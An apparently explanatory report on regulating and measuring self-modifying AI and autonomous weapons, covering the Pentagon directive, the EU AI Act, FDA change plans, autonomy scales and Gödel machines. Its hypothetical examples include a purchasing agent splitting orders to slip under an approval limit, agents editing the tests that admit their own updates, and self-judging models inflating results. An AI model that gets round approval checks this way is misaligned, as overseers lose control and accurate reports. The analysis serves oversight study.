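An approval, like an autonomy score, applies to the version of a machine that somebody tested. If the depot's drone passes its acceptance test on Monday and raises its alarm threshold on Tuesday, the certificate no longer describes the drone in use. A regulator can require a new test after every change, but retesting takes time. It can agree in advance which changes need no test, but nobody can list every useful change beforehand. It can also forbid the machine to change while in use, but then the machine cannot adapt. Much therefore depends on who decides whether a change is big enough to need a new test.

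### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 definition, which FAS reported at the time, used the phrase "human operator", but the change makes no practical difference because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

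The directive's central test is whether commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a US government paper that calls the word flexible, because the right level can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. A commander can meet the test before launch by deciding where, when, how and why to use the weapon, so nobody has to control it by hand.

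Officials have described the directive in conflicting ways. When the revision appeared, Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented it, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). In 2026 a Defense Department official told reporters that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Horowitz's description fits the text, which sets out how the Pentagon may approve weapons that choose their own targets.

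Commanders need to know how a weapon will behave to make a sound judgment before launch, so the directive requires operators to be trained in what the weapon can and cannot do. It also requires the weapon to finish its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or request further input. If the weapon's software changes after the training, the commander's judgment may be based on how an earlier version behaved.

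The directive deals with such changes through testing and senior review. Any change made after the initial operational tests must undergo verification and testing to show that it has not degraded critical safety features. Testers also look for new "operating states", such as a mode in which the weapon waits and checks a target again. The Pentagon's testing director can order extra tests for each new or revised state, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require repeating operational tests on the whole system.

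Most autonomous weapons require senior review, though some are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend ships or bases against incoming missiles. Three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. The weapon needs their approval again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them.

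Suppose an armed drone finds and attacks enemy radar transmitters by itself, and engineers retrain the network that decides which signals are hostile. The drone may now attack different things, although a list of its operating states might look the same because it still searches, tracks and attacks. The testing rule still applies, because it covers any change. Whether the drone also needs a new senior review depends on the word "substantially", for which the directive gives no measure. The drone is compared with the version that officials last approved, so 50 small changes count together, but only if somebody assesses their combined effect.

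The directive's passage on retesting does not mention machine learning, but the Congressional Research Service gives learning as an example of a change that would require a weapon to be tested again. That is a sensible reading, and it would make learning during a mission very hard to justify. If a drone retuned itself after every flight and each round of tests took a week, it would always fly in an untested version. Engineers could still collect data in flight, retrain the network on the ground and test the result before the next mission.

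The directive also requires speed for safety reasons. Before a weapon enters service, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Engineers can introduce new faults just as quickly, so retesting has to keep up with their changes.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review for urgent military need, and the directive does not cover unarmed vehicles or autonomous cyber capabilities. It would therefore not apply to an unarmed patrol drone at a military base, or to a software agent that rewrites its own tools while breaking into enemy computers.

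### The push for speed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no replacement appears to have become public by late November, which leaves the 2023 text as the latest known version. The Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days, so they may learn of a revision before the public does.

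Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the Pentagon that he doubted 90 days left enough time to analyse the risks, including friendly fire against US troops. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review, so outsiders have little evidence of how well the existing rules work.

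There is also disagreement over what the update should contain. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them. CSIS wants the term "autonomous weapon system" to cover the software that assigns targets to drones as well as the drones themselves. This would close a gap for systems that change, because one edit to the command software could alter what 1,000 drones attack without changing the code on any of them, and a reviewer who inspected only the drones would miss the change.

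The Pentagon had already changed its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its report. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person starting each action, and envisions moving to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, that is a change from level 5 to level 6 at best, and to level 7 if the person learns of the action too late to veto it. The doctrine also says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". It warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

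The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The reply describes current practice, so it is consistent with the doctrine's new chapter, which describes a possible future. The doctrine also states that AI can analyse intelligence at a scale and speed far beyond human capacity, and Bainbridge thought it was impossible to monitor a computer's decisions in that situation.

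The Senate Armed Services Committee included rules for autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but makes it more specific. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way for people to intervene or stop them, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, so that the Pentagon could not abolish it by revising its own policy.

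The records would be especially useful for weapons that change, because investigators could find out which version of the logic chose a target. The draft also creates a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. But it leaves testing to the office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. That office also decides when a changed weapon needs further tests, so fewer of these tests could take place even under a stricter law.

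Another Pentagon policy limits repeated safety reviews to avoid delay. Under a memorandum on weapons that shoot down drones, the services are not to repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk", according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. This saves unnecessary work when nothing has changed, but after a change, someone must judge whether it creates a new risk before the review that would normally determine this.

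The Pentagon was more cautious about code that AI systems write. An instruction in force since 8 September 2026 encourages developers to use AI but treats its code as "unverified input", according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical or security-critical function. The developers remain accountable for the code and must record which models and significant datasets they used. MeriTalk reports that the review rules also cover scripts and automated tests, which is useful because an AI system that writes both a program and its tests could hide a fault in the program with a weak test.

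This is the clearest requirement in US military policy that a person approve a machine's edits. But it is aimed at developers who use AI tools, and it probably does not cover a weapon that adjusts its own neural network in the field, where there is no new code to read and no developer at work. The requirement also depends on someone knowing which functions are critical. A reviewer who read only Knight Capital's new code would have had no reason to suspect that it could reactivate a forgotten function.

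### Changes agreed in advance

Civilian regulators have relied more on deciding beforehand which changes are acceptable. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which does not apply to purely military systems, sets duties for "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring, credit scoring and the safety of critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand what the system can and cannot do, avoid over-relying on it, disregard its output and stop it. Article 14 covers the system's operation and does not give overseers a say over updates.

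Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning after they go on sale to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs become the input for later learning. Suppose a hiring program ranks 100 applicants and the recruiter interviews only the top 20. If the program learns from the interviews, it gets no data on whether it was wrong about the other 80. The depot's drone has the same problem. It learned from its false alarms, but when it ignores an intruder there is no alarm, so it gets no correction to learn from.

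After a "substantial modification", Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that keep learning, the article exempts changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented at the first assessment. If the drone fell under the Act, its maker could declare that the alarm threshold may move between 0.65 and 0.80. A move to 0.75 would then need no new assessment, but the move to 0.90 would be outside that range.

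A range is easy to check, but it must be chosen well. The man behind the bush scored 0.84, so a threshold of 0.80 would still have caught him, but a maker who had declared a range up to 0.90 would have approved the harmful edit in advance. For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider does the assessment itself, so the company that wants to change its product also decides how much change is safe. An amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to a July 2026 report in the National Law Review.

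The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar system for medical devices, but it reviews the list of changes itself. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

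A hypothetical program flags possible bleeding in brain scans of adults. Its plan allows retraining on new scans from adults. Each new version must find at least 184 of 200 bleeds in a test set and wrongly flag at most 80 of 800 healthy scans.

| Proposed change | Test result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on new adult scans | 188 bleeds found, 72 false flags | Inside the plan: the manufacturer can release it |
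| Retrain on new adult scans | 190 bleeds found, 96 false flags | The planned kind of change, but it fails the test: no release under the plan |
| Extend the program to children | Any | Outside the plan: new submission to the FDA |

The middle row shows why the plan needs more than a list of permitted changes. The retrained version finds more bleeds than the version above it, but it would also give doctors more false flags. The fixed limits also prevent a slow decline. If the plan instead allowed each version to be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could lower performance by ten points without breaking the rule.

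Such plans suit changes that a manufacturer can describe and measure beforehand, such as retraining on more data. They are much less suited to an agent that rewrites its own program. "The agent may improve its route planning" is too vague to serve as a plan, which would have to specify which code the agent may change and which tests every version must pass.

Aviation regulators separate systems that finish learning before they enter service from systems that keep learning afterward. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety calls these "learned" and "learning" AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that finish their training before approval and leaves learning during operation for later. In the roadmap's terms, the neural networks that corrected the modified F-15 in flight were learning systems, while a network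 that engineers retrain between flights and then freeze is a learned one.

Freezing a model is the simplest way to ensure that the approved version is the one that flies. Engineers are still responsible for change, since they have to decide when the frozen model is out of date. Freezing also gives up the main benefit of the F-15 design, adapting in flight. Runtime assurance could let a regulator accept an adaptive system for hazards that a fixed monitor can measure.

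### Weapons that evolve, and the talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In a 2018 position paper, China included change after deployment in its definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. It listed five features: lethality, no human control during the whole task, no way to stop the weapon once started, indiscriminate effects, and "evolution", by which China meant that the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

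China deserves credit for naming the problem, but its definition would cover very few weapons. If a weapon must have all five features to qualify, one that rewrites its own targeting rules is excluded as long as it has an off switch. An army has little reason to want a weapon it cannot stop, so a ban using this definition would require its signatories to give up almost nothing.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. The ban on unpredictable weapons is based on what a weapon does, so it could cover a fixed neural network that behaves erratically as well as a network that learns. Predictability is also harder to achieve with a learning weapon, because the user has to predict what it will do both now and after it has learned.

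The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that governments gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, and opponents included the United States, Russia and Israel, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The treaty works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a decision.

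Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference. But the new mandate does not settle which weapons to ban or restrict, so any rule for weapons that learn in use is at least two years away.

### Does self-modification break meaningful human control?

Many supporters of binding rules want weapons to remain under "meaningful human control". According to The Cove, 42 states endorsed the phrase in a joint statement to the UN experts in September 2025. The phrase sounds stricter than the US test of appropriate judgment, but it also needs a definition.

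The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an account of meaningful human control in 2018. Calvert (2025) summarises its two conditions in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*. Under "tracking", the system must respond to human reasons and intentions. Under "tracing", at least one person must be able to control the system and must bear moral responsibility for what it does. Neither condition requires anyone to operate the machine directly, and the person responsible may be its designer.

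The drone's new alarm threshold shows how an edit can break tracking. The guard uses the drone because he wants to know about intruders and does not want to get up for foxes. Raising the threshold to 0.90 serves the second reason but neglects the first, so the drone responded to the wrong one of the guard's reasons.

An edit can also improve tracking. If the drone learned to tell a fox from a crawling man, it would serve both of the guard's reasons better than the version its makers approved. But a learning system improves on whatever its feedback measures, and the drone's feedback counted false alarms but not missed burglars. Calvert is therefore too generous in writing that one can assume an automated car that uses AI is learning to follow human reasons better.

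Tracing depends on what people knew and what they could do. Before the edit, the guard understood the drone's rule and could recall the drone. Afterwards he could still recall it but did not know the rule had changed, so it would be unfair to blame him for the burglary. The outcome can still be traced to the engineer who let the drone edit its threshold, because she could have foreseen that the threshold might rise too far and could have set a limit.

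This gets harder as the machine's freedom grows. If the drone rewrites its route planner, and later rewrites the procedure it uses to judge new route planners, the engineer may not be able to foresee even what kind of change will follow. She remains responsible for switching on a process she could not predict, but she no longer controls its results in any useful sense. An admission gate can restore tracing if the person who approves a change understands its effects. If that person approves it without understanding them, the company can record who approved the change but lacks the control that tracing requires.

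A system that modifies itself can therefore still meet both conditions, but people have to establish them again after each significant change. If a company demonstrated meaningful human control of a drone at launch, that provides very little evidence of such control over the drone's hundredth version.

### Are oversight duties empty?

Some critics doubt that people can fully carry out such duties. Calvert cites Horowitz and Scharre, who objected as early as 2015 to the continued use of "meaningful human control" without a consensus on it or a clear way to apply it. Most rules for AI rest on a more basic assumption, that a person can observe a system, evaluate it and intervene in time to make a difference. A commentary in the National Law Review warns that this assumption may not hold for AI systems that help build their successors.

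Its own proposals still rely on people. Firms would need documented human approval before a model modifies itself, and a named senior employee would be accountable for each highly autonomous system. That person would have the authority to pause the system and enough understanding to know when. The proposals follow the example of financial regulation, under which brokers name the people who supervise their automated trading.

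As a broker, Knight Capital had a duty to supervise its software, so it could not blame the software, and its penalty gave other brokers a reason to check their installations. But that duty did not stop the router while it was trading.

The case for oversight is stronger when people approve limits instead of every change. The depot company's engineer had time to review 36 of the fleet's 120 daily changes. If 100 of the 120 are adjustments within limits she approved in advance, she can review the other 20 in 3 hours and 20 minutes, at 10 minutes each. She then has time left to check whether the limits still make sense.

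If the drone sorts its own edits into routine and non-routine, one bad edit to the sorting rule could let every later change skip the engineer's review. The drone therefore must not be able to edit that rule, and the engineer should review any change to it before it takes effect.

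## Measuring autonomy from behaviour and from code, 2014 to 2026

An engineer who approves limits instead of individual changes still has to find out when a machine has exceeded them. A measure of autonomy could help her if its value changed whenever the machine changed in a way that matters. Since 2014, researchers have proposed measures based on a machine's design, its results, its visible behaviour or its code. Most of them can miss a change the machine makes to itself, or register one for the wrong reason.

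### Scoring the design or the results

ALFUS tied every score to a mission and its surroundings. Durst and Gray (2014), in *Levels of Autonomy and Autonomous System Performance Assessment for Intelligent Unmanned Systems*, instead used "non-contextual autonomy potential", which scores a vehicle's design without reference to any mission. A buyer can use it to compare two drones before either has flown. But the score would not change if a drone raised its alarm threshold, because the drone would still have the same camera, recogniser and route planner.

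In 2020 Antsaklis, in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, ignored the design and looked only at what a machine achieves. In his definition, a machine is autonomous only relative to particular goals and particular uncertainties. It has to reach every one of the goals, whichever of the uncertainties it meets, without outside help. Its level of autonomy is

L = M_G × M_U

where M_G reflects the number, difficulty and importance of the goals, and M_U the size and frequency of the uncertainties. He also assumes that the help a machine needs, M_I, is inversely proportional to the uncertainty it can cope with. If M_I = 1/M_U, the level is also M_G/M_I, or goals divided by interventions.

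Antsaklis tries both formulas on the car industry's levels, which run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). He sets the goal at 10 for every level, since each car has to drive as well as a person on normal roads, and then assigns the other numbers by hand. For interventions he offers two sets of numbers:

| Car level | Interventions, first version | L | Interventions, second version | L |
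|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 20 | 8 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 40 | 6 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 60 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 80 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 1/10 | 100 | 1/10 | 100 |

In the first version, going from level 0 to level 1 removes 95 per cent of the interventions, which seems high for basic driver assistance. In the second, nearly all of the gain in autonomy comes at level 5. A level 4 car scores 80 in the first version and 5 in the second, so the formula can rank cars that share a goal but is a poor measure of how much their autonomy differs.

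Antsaklis rates an adaptive controller above a fixed one because it copes with larger changes in the machine it controls. His definition deliberately leaves out how a machine succeeds, so, like ALFUS, it doesn't distinguish a drone that retunes itself from one that follows a good fixed rule. That makes sense for a buyer, who cares about results, but a supervisor also needs to know what surprises the machine may cause, and M_U counts only those it can handle.

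### Watching from outside

An observer who meets an unfamiliar drone doesn't know its goals and can't inspect its design. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, proposes estimating a minimum level of autonomy from the drone's actions alone. The observer records the actions as a string of symbols and measures its edit distance from a string in a table of what a human operator would do. In its simplest form, edit distance is the number of symbols one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. Pittman treats a larger distance as a sign of more autonomy. A distance below 2 means level 1 on the car industry's scale, 2.0 to 2.9 means level 2, and so on up to level 5 at 5.0 to 5.9.

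Pittman wants such a measure because a machine in use may turn out more or less autonomous than its designers stated, for example because it has modified itself. The method can be applied without the maker's help. However, it measures how far a machine's behaviour differs from a human's, which is not the same as autonomy. A drone that flies exactly as a skilled pilot would fly it scores 0, while one that veers around the yard with a damaged rotor scores high. The distance also grows with the length of the recording, so a drone that makes one unusual turn an hour would exceed the highest value in the table after an eight-hour night.

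The algorithm also discards any action missing from the human table, a flaw that matters more for machines that change themselves. If the drone develops a manoeuvre that no pilot has flown, the algorithm doesn't count it, although a supervisor would especially want to know about it. Pittman acknowledges that the method covers only actions with a recorded human equivalent, and presents it as a proposal without an experiment.

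### Scales for software agents

A software agent's code is easier to obtain than an unknown drone's. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon and colleagues (2025) score an agent by inspecting its orchestration code, the program that connects a language model to its tools, for what the agent can affect and how people oversee it. Because the agent doesn't have to run, the method is cheap and safe, and a company could repeat it after every edit to that code. It would not reveal a change in the model's weights or a stored note telling the agent to ignore the east gate.

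In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues (2025) grade an agent's autonomy by its user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer, with the agent doing more at each step. The scale resembles Sheridan and Verplank's, and neither measures how much an agent has changed itself. An agent can rewrite half its tools while its user remains an approver.

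*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) ranks agents by how much of the program's flow the model controls. At the highest level, the model can write and run new code. Writing code therefore raises an agent's grade only once, and an agent that has rewritten a hundred tools gets the same grade as an agent that has rewritten one.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures an agent's ability by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and running the agent on the same tasks. The agent's "time horizon" is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. If an edit to its code makes the agent more capable, its horizon should rise when METR tests the new version. But METR warned in 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable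 with its current tasks, so an edit that doubled an agent's horizon from 20 hours to 40 could go unnoticed.

Usage logs record what people let agents do outside a test. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of such logs in 2026. Logs can record how long an agent works before its user steps in, but that time depends on both the agent and the user. Longer unattended runs might mean the agent has improved, or that its users have stopped checking, as people did in the complacency experiments when the automation seemed steady.

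### One rewritten tool, three scores

Suppose the depot company has a software agent that buys spare parts. Its purchasing tool asks an engineer to approve any order above €100. Single items arrive sooner than bulk orders, so the agent rewrites the tool to order every item separately. Four batteries at €60 each used to be one order of €240, which needed approval, but are now four orders of €60 that don't need it. A €150 motor still needs approval.

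Approvals fall from 8 a week to 2. If keeping the drones supplied is a goal worth 10 and each approval counts as one intervention, the goal's value divided by the number of interventions rises from 10/8 = 1.25 to 10/2 = 5.

An observer could extend Pittman's method to a purchasing agent by comparing the agent with a human buyer who has the same spending limit. The human would check the stock, ask, wait and order, first for the batteries and then for the motor. The agent used to do the same, so the distance was 0. After the rewrite, it checks, orders four times, and then checks, asks, waits and orders. Turning the human's sequence into the agent's takes 3 edits: replace the first "ask" and the first "wait" with orders, and insert another order.

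The third measure is a simple inspection in the manner of Cihon and colleagues, which looks for an approval step in the code.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Goals divided by interventions | 1.25 | 5 |
| Edit distance from a human buyer | 0 (level 1) | 3 (level 3) |
| Approval step for orders above €100 | Present | Present |

The rewrite looks like a success on the first measure, because the agent does the same work with a quarter of the help. The inspection reveals nothing wrong, though a careful inspector who also read the ordering routine might see that the approval step now rarely applies. The edit distance shows that something changed, but it would be just as large if the agent had found three harmless shortcuts.

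All three could also miss a worse edit. If the agent changed its rule for comparing suppliers and began to buy untested batteries from the cheapest one, it might still ask for as many approvals, in the same order, using the same approval step. For the edit that split the orders, the company would learn more from the amount spent without approval, which rises from nothing to €240 out of €390 in the example. However, someone has to think of measuring that amount before the agent finds the gap.

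### Definitions that mention self-change

Some definitions of autonomy require that a system can change itself in some way. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) quotes the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, which reserves autonomy for a system "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal without external intervention". This is stricter than everyday usage, and it depends on whether the system can change its own purpose rather than its code. The purchasing agent isn't autonomous by this definition even after it rewrites its tool, because it still buys drone parts. An agent with fixed code might be autonomous if it decided by itself to start buying trucks.

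Gipiškis and colleagues adapt a different scale for general-purpose AI, which includes chatbots and the agents built on them. They ask whether a system is transparent, whether it always gives the same output for the same input, whether it learns in operation, whether it can adjust its connections to the world with help from others, and whether it can modify or copy itself. Self-modification appears only at the sixth and highest level.

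This scale is based on the right property, but many real agents don't fit it. Levels 3 to 6 all require transparency, meaning that a supervisor can see how the system turns inputs into outputs. An agent that runs on an opaque neural network and rewrites its own tools therefore has no level. A level 6 system also gets the same grade before and after it edits its own code, because the grade measures ability rather than use. The scale is more useful as a list of risks. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that each level adds risks to those below it, so a self-modifying system can still be misused by malicious people or learn to game its reward. They advise against building autonomous systems from general-purpose models unless someone has verified that adequate supervision is in place.

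A change is also not always an improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classification Roman Yampolskiy proposed in 2015. At the first level, a program alters its code without necessarily performing better, as some computer viruses do. A second-level program improves its performance within a fixed method, and a third-level program improves its ability to improve. Supervisors can't ignore the first level, because an edit that doesn't improve performance can still remove a safeguard.

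*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) uses a classification that is more useful for oversight, with three categories: changes that last only for one episode, changes that persist into later work, and changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future updates. The rewritten purchasing tool belongs to the second category. If the agent also edited the test that decides which rewritten tools it keeps, that edit would belong to the third, because every later tool would have to pass a test the agent had altered.

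### Grading self-improvement

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere, proposed a five-level scale for AI that improves itself. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, a system at the first level follows improvement procedures designed by engineers. It then begins to choose how to upgrade itself, and later decides what new information or experience it needs and adapts after release. At the last level, it keeps refining the methods that people use to improve AI.

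The paper had not been peer reviewed when Live Science described it in *Could AI ever build itself?* Peter Bentley of University College London told the magazine it was "nonsense" to expect AI systems to start producing better and better successors by themselves, because they would also have to improve their hardware and test themselves exhaustively in the real world. Kayla Blomquist of the University of Oxford pointed out that the paper describes a gradual handover of responsibility, so there may never be an obvious last model built by people. If she is right, regulators can't wait for a clear threshold before deciding who approves changes.

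The scale measures who makes decisions, not how good they are, so an agent could run its whole upgrade process alone and still get steadily worse. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes automation, which concerns who makes each decision, from learning, which concerns whether experience changes it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a separate review, notes that the September scale's autonomy levels and the strength of the evidence describe different aspects of improvement.

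In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) make evidence part of their scale for robots. They separate the system that does the task from the procedure that improves it, and ask whether the gains hold for one task or several.

| Level | What the robot changes by itself | Where it improves |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing that it keeps | – |
| L1 | How it does the task | One task |
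| L2 | Also how it improves | One task |
| L3 | How it does the tasks | Several tasks |
| L4 | Also how it improves | Several tasks |
| L5 | As L4, with independent evidence that later improvements become more effective | Several tasks |

A drone that learns to ignore foxes at one depot might be at L1. If it also rewrote how it chooses its training footage, it would reach L2. Zhou and colleagues found no robot in the literature that met their definition of recursive self-improvement, which L5 requires.

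The order of the levels is more useful to people who want capable robots than to people who supervise them. An L3 robot improves at many tasks by a fixed procedure that an engineer can study once. An L2 robot can change its procedure, which makes its next change harder to foresee, but it ranks lower because it improves at only one task. A supervisor would do better to consider separately whether a robot can change its procedure and whether it improves at more than one task than to rely on its level.

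### Has the procedure really improved?

To find out whether a program has become better at improving itself, researchers have to compare its old and new improvement procedures from the same starting point and with the same computing budget. Suppose the old procedure raises a program's test score from 50 to 60. The program then revises the procedure, and the new one raises the score from 60 to 66. The smaller gain doesn't show that the new procedure is worse, because improvement may be harder from 60. If the new procedure reaches 63 when it starts from the original program with the same budget, it is better than the old one. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls for such controlled comparisons because extra resources or a better starting point can otherwise be mistaken for a better method.

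Few studies that claim a better improvement procedure compare it with the old one under equal conditions. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reviewed 114 studies in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, of which 90 described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Twenty-six of the 90 claimed a better improvement procedure. Of those, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 gave the old and new procedures identical starting points and matched budgets. Only 22 per cent of the 90 evaluated two or more complete reruns, so many of the reported gains could depend on one lucky run.

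Chen and colleagues drew their studies from a single preprint archive, and missing evidence doesn't prove that a claim is false. But they cite cases in which a system's own tests gave misleading results. In one robotics study, changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never succeeded at the task. In another study, a model judging its own work accepted more and more of its answers, although a hidden check showed that they were no more accurate.

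### How much research Claude leads

Anthropic uses an index to estimate the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads". The estimate was under 1 per cent in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. The index is based on the company's work rather than Claude's code, so a change that Claude made to its own tools would affect the index only if it altered who led the work.

Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. The model in the audit that judged itself shows how such ratings can go wrong, but it is not evidence that this index's ratings did. Anthropic could check them by having people rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings. In a similar check for Chen and colleagues' audit, a human independently coded a random sample of studies and a third reader settled disagreements.

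Even if the ratings were accurate, Claude's share would be hard to interpret. If people led 99 projects in February and Claude led 1, Claude's share was 1 per cent. If people still led 99 in August and Claude led 35 that nobody would otherwise have started, its share would be 26 per cent, although people had handed over nothing. The share could also reach 26 per cent because people had handed about a quarter of their projects to Claude. In both cases people would have more of Claude's work to oversee, but in the second they might also lose practice at leading projects.

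*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that greater AI participation in research doesn't by itself demonstrate recursive self-improvement, because the improvements from one cycle must also add to the capacity for further improvement. For example, Claude could lead a quarter of the research at Anthropic without making research over the next three months any faster.

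## Programs that rewrite their own code, from proofs to test scores

Computer scientists have long asked how a program could improve itself without a person checking each change. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed that the program prove each change is useful before making it. He named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel. Nobody has built a full version, and existing self-rewriting programs rely on test scores instead of proofs.

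### How a Gödel machine works

The machine can start with quite ordinary software, and it improves itself in four steps:

1. Programmers give it a problem solver, which does the actual job, and a proof searcher. They also write axioms, which are statements the searcher may take as true. These describe the hardware, the surroundings, the rewards and the machine's own initial program.
2. While the problem solver works, the searcher looks for a possible rewrite together with a proof that the rewrite is useful.
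3. The search succeeds when the machine proves that making the rewrite now leads to higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is.
4. The machine carries out the rewrite, which can replace anything, including the proof searcher.

Utility is usually the total reward the machine can expect from now (time t) until the end of its life (time T):

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

The comparison in step 3 accounts for later opportunities. Suppose a machine has 100 hours left and earns 10 points an hour. It finds edit A, which would raise this to 11 points but delete the proof searcher. With 20 more hours of searching, it would find edit B, which raises the rate to 15. Edit A yields 100 × 11 = 1,100 points, while waiting for B yields 20 × 10 + 80 × 15 = 1,400. Edit A is therefore worse than waiting, and if the axioms are true, the machine can't prove otherwise. If A left the searcher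 in place, the machine could make both edits and earn 20 × 11 + 80 × 15 = 1,420, so it would be right to make A at once. Schmidhuber therefore calls every rewrite the machine makes "globally optimal".

That guarantee depends on the axioms and the utility function. If the axioms include a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared for the depot's drone, but it really brakes at 4, a rewrite that sends the drone across the fence can still have a valid proof. If the utility function counts false alarms but not missed burglars, the machine might prove that it should raise its alarm threshold. The machine can even replace its utility function if it proves that the new one is better by the standard of the old one. People influence these rewrites by writing the axioms and the utility function, and the design includes no later step for human approval.

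### Why the proofs are hard to find

Some proofs are easy. For example, if an edit makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast, the machine may be able to show that the edit will save more time than it takes to install. The machine only needs to show which choice is better, so it doesn't have to calculate the exact benefit.

Most useful edits are harder to prove beneficial. To prove that a new image recogniser will serve the depot better, the drone would need axioms about foxes, burglars and cameras, and would have to work out what a neural network does with pictures it has not yet seen. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give an example from software in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Giving a coding agent an extra testing tool seems helpful, but the tool may confuse the agent, depending on how its language model was trained and what task it has. They consider it impossible in practice to prove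 such changes beneficial without restrictive assumptions.

Schmidhuber accepted that his machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it can't prove with the time and memory it has. He thought this should not worry anyone, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". But engineers often adopt unproven improvements after testing them. A Gödel machine can also learn from trials, because it can treat its observations as theorems. It must still derive from its axioms what those observations imply about future rewards, which is the hard part for a fox detector.

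### Rice's theorem

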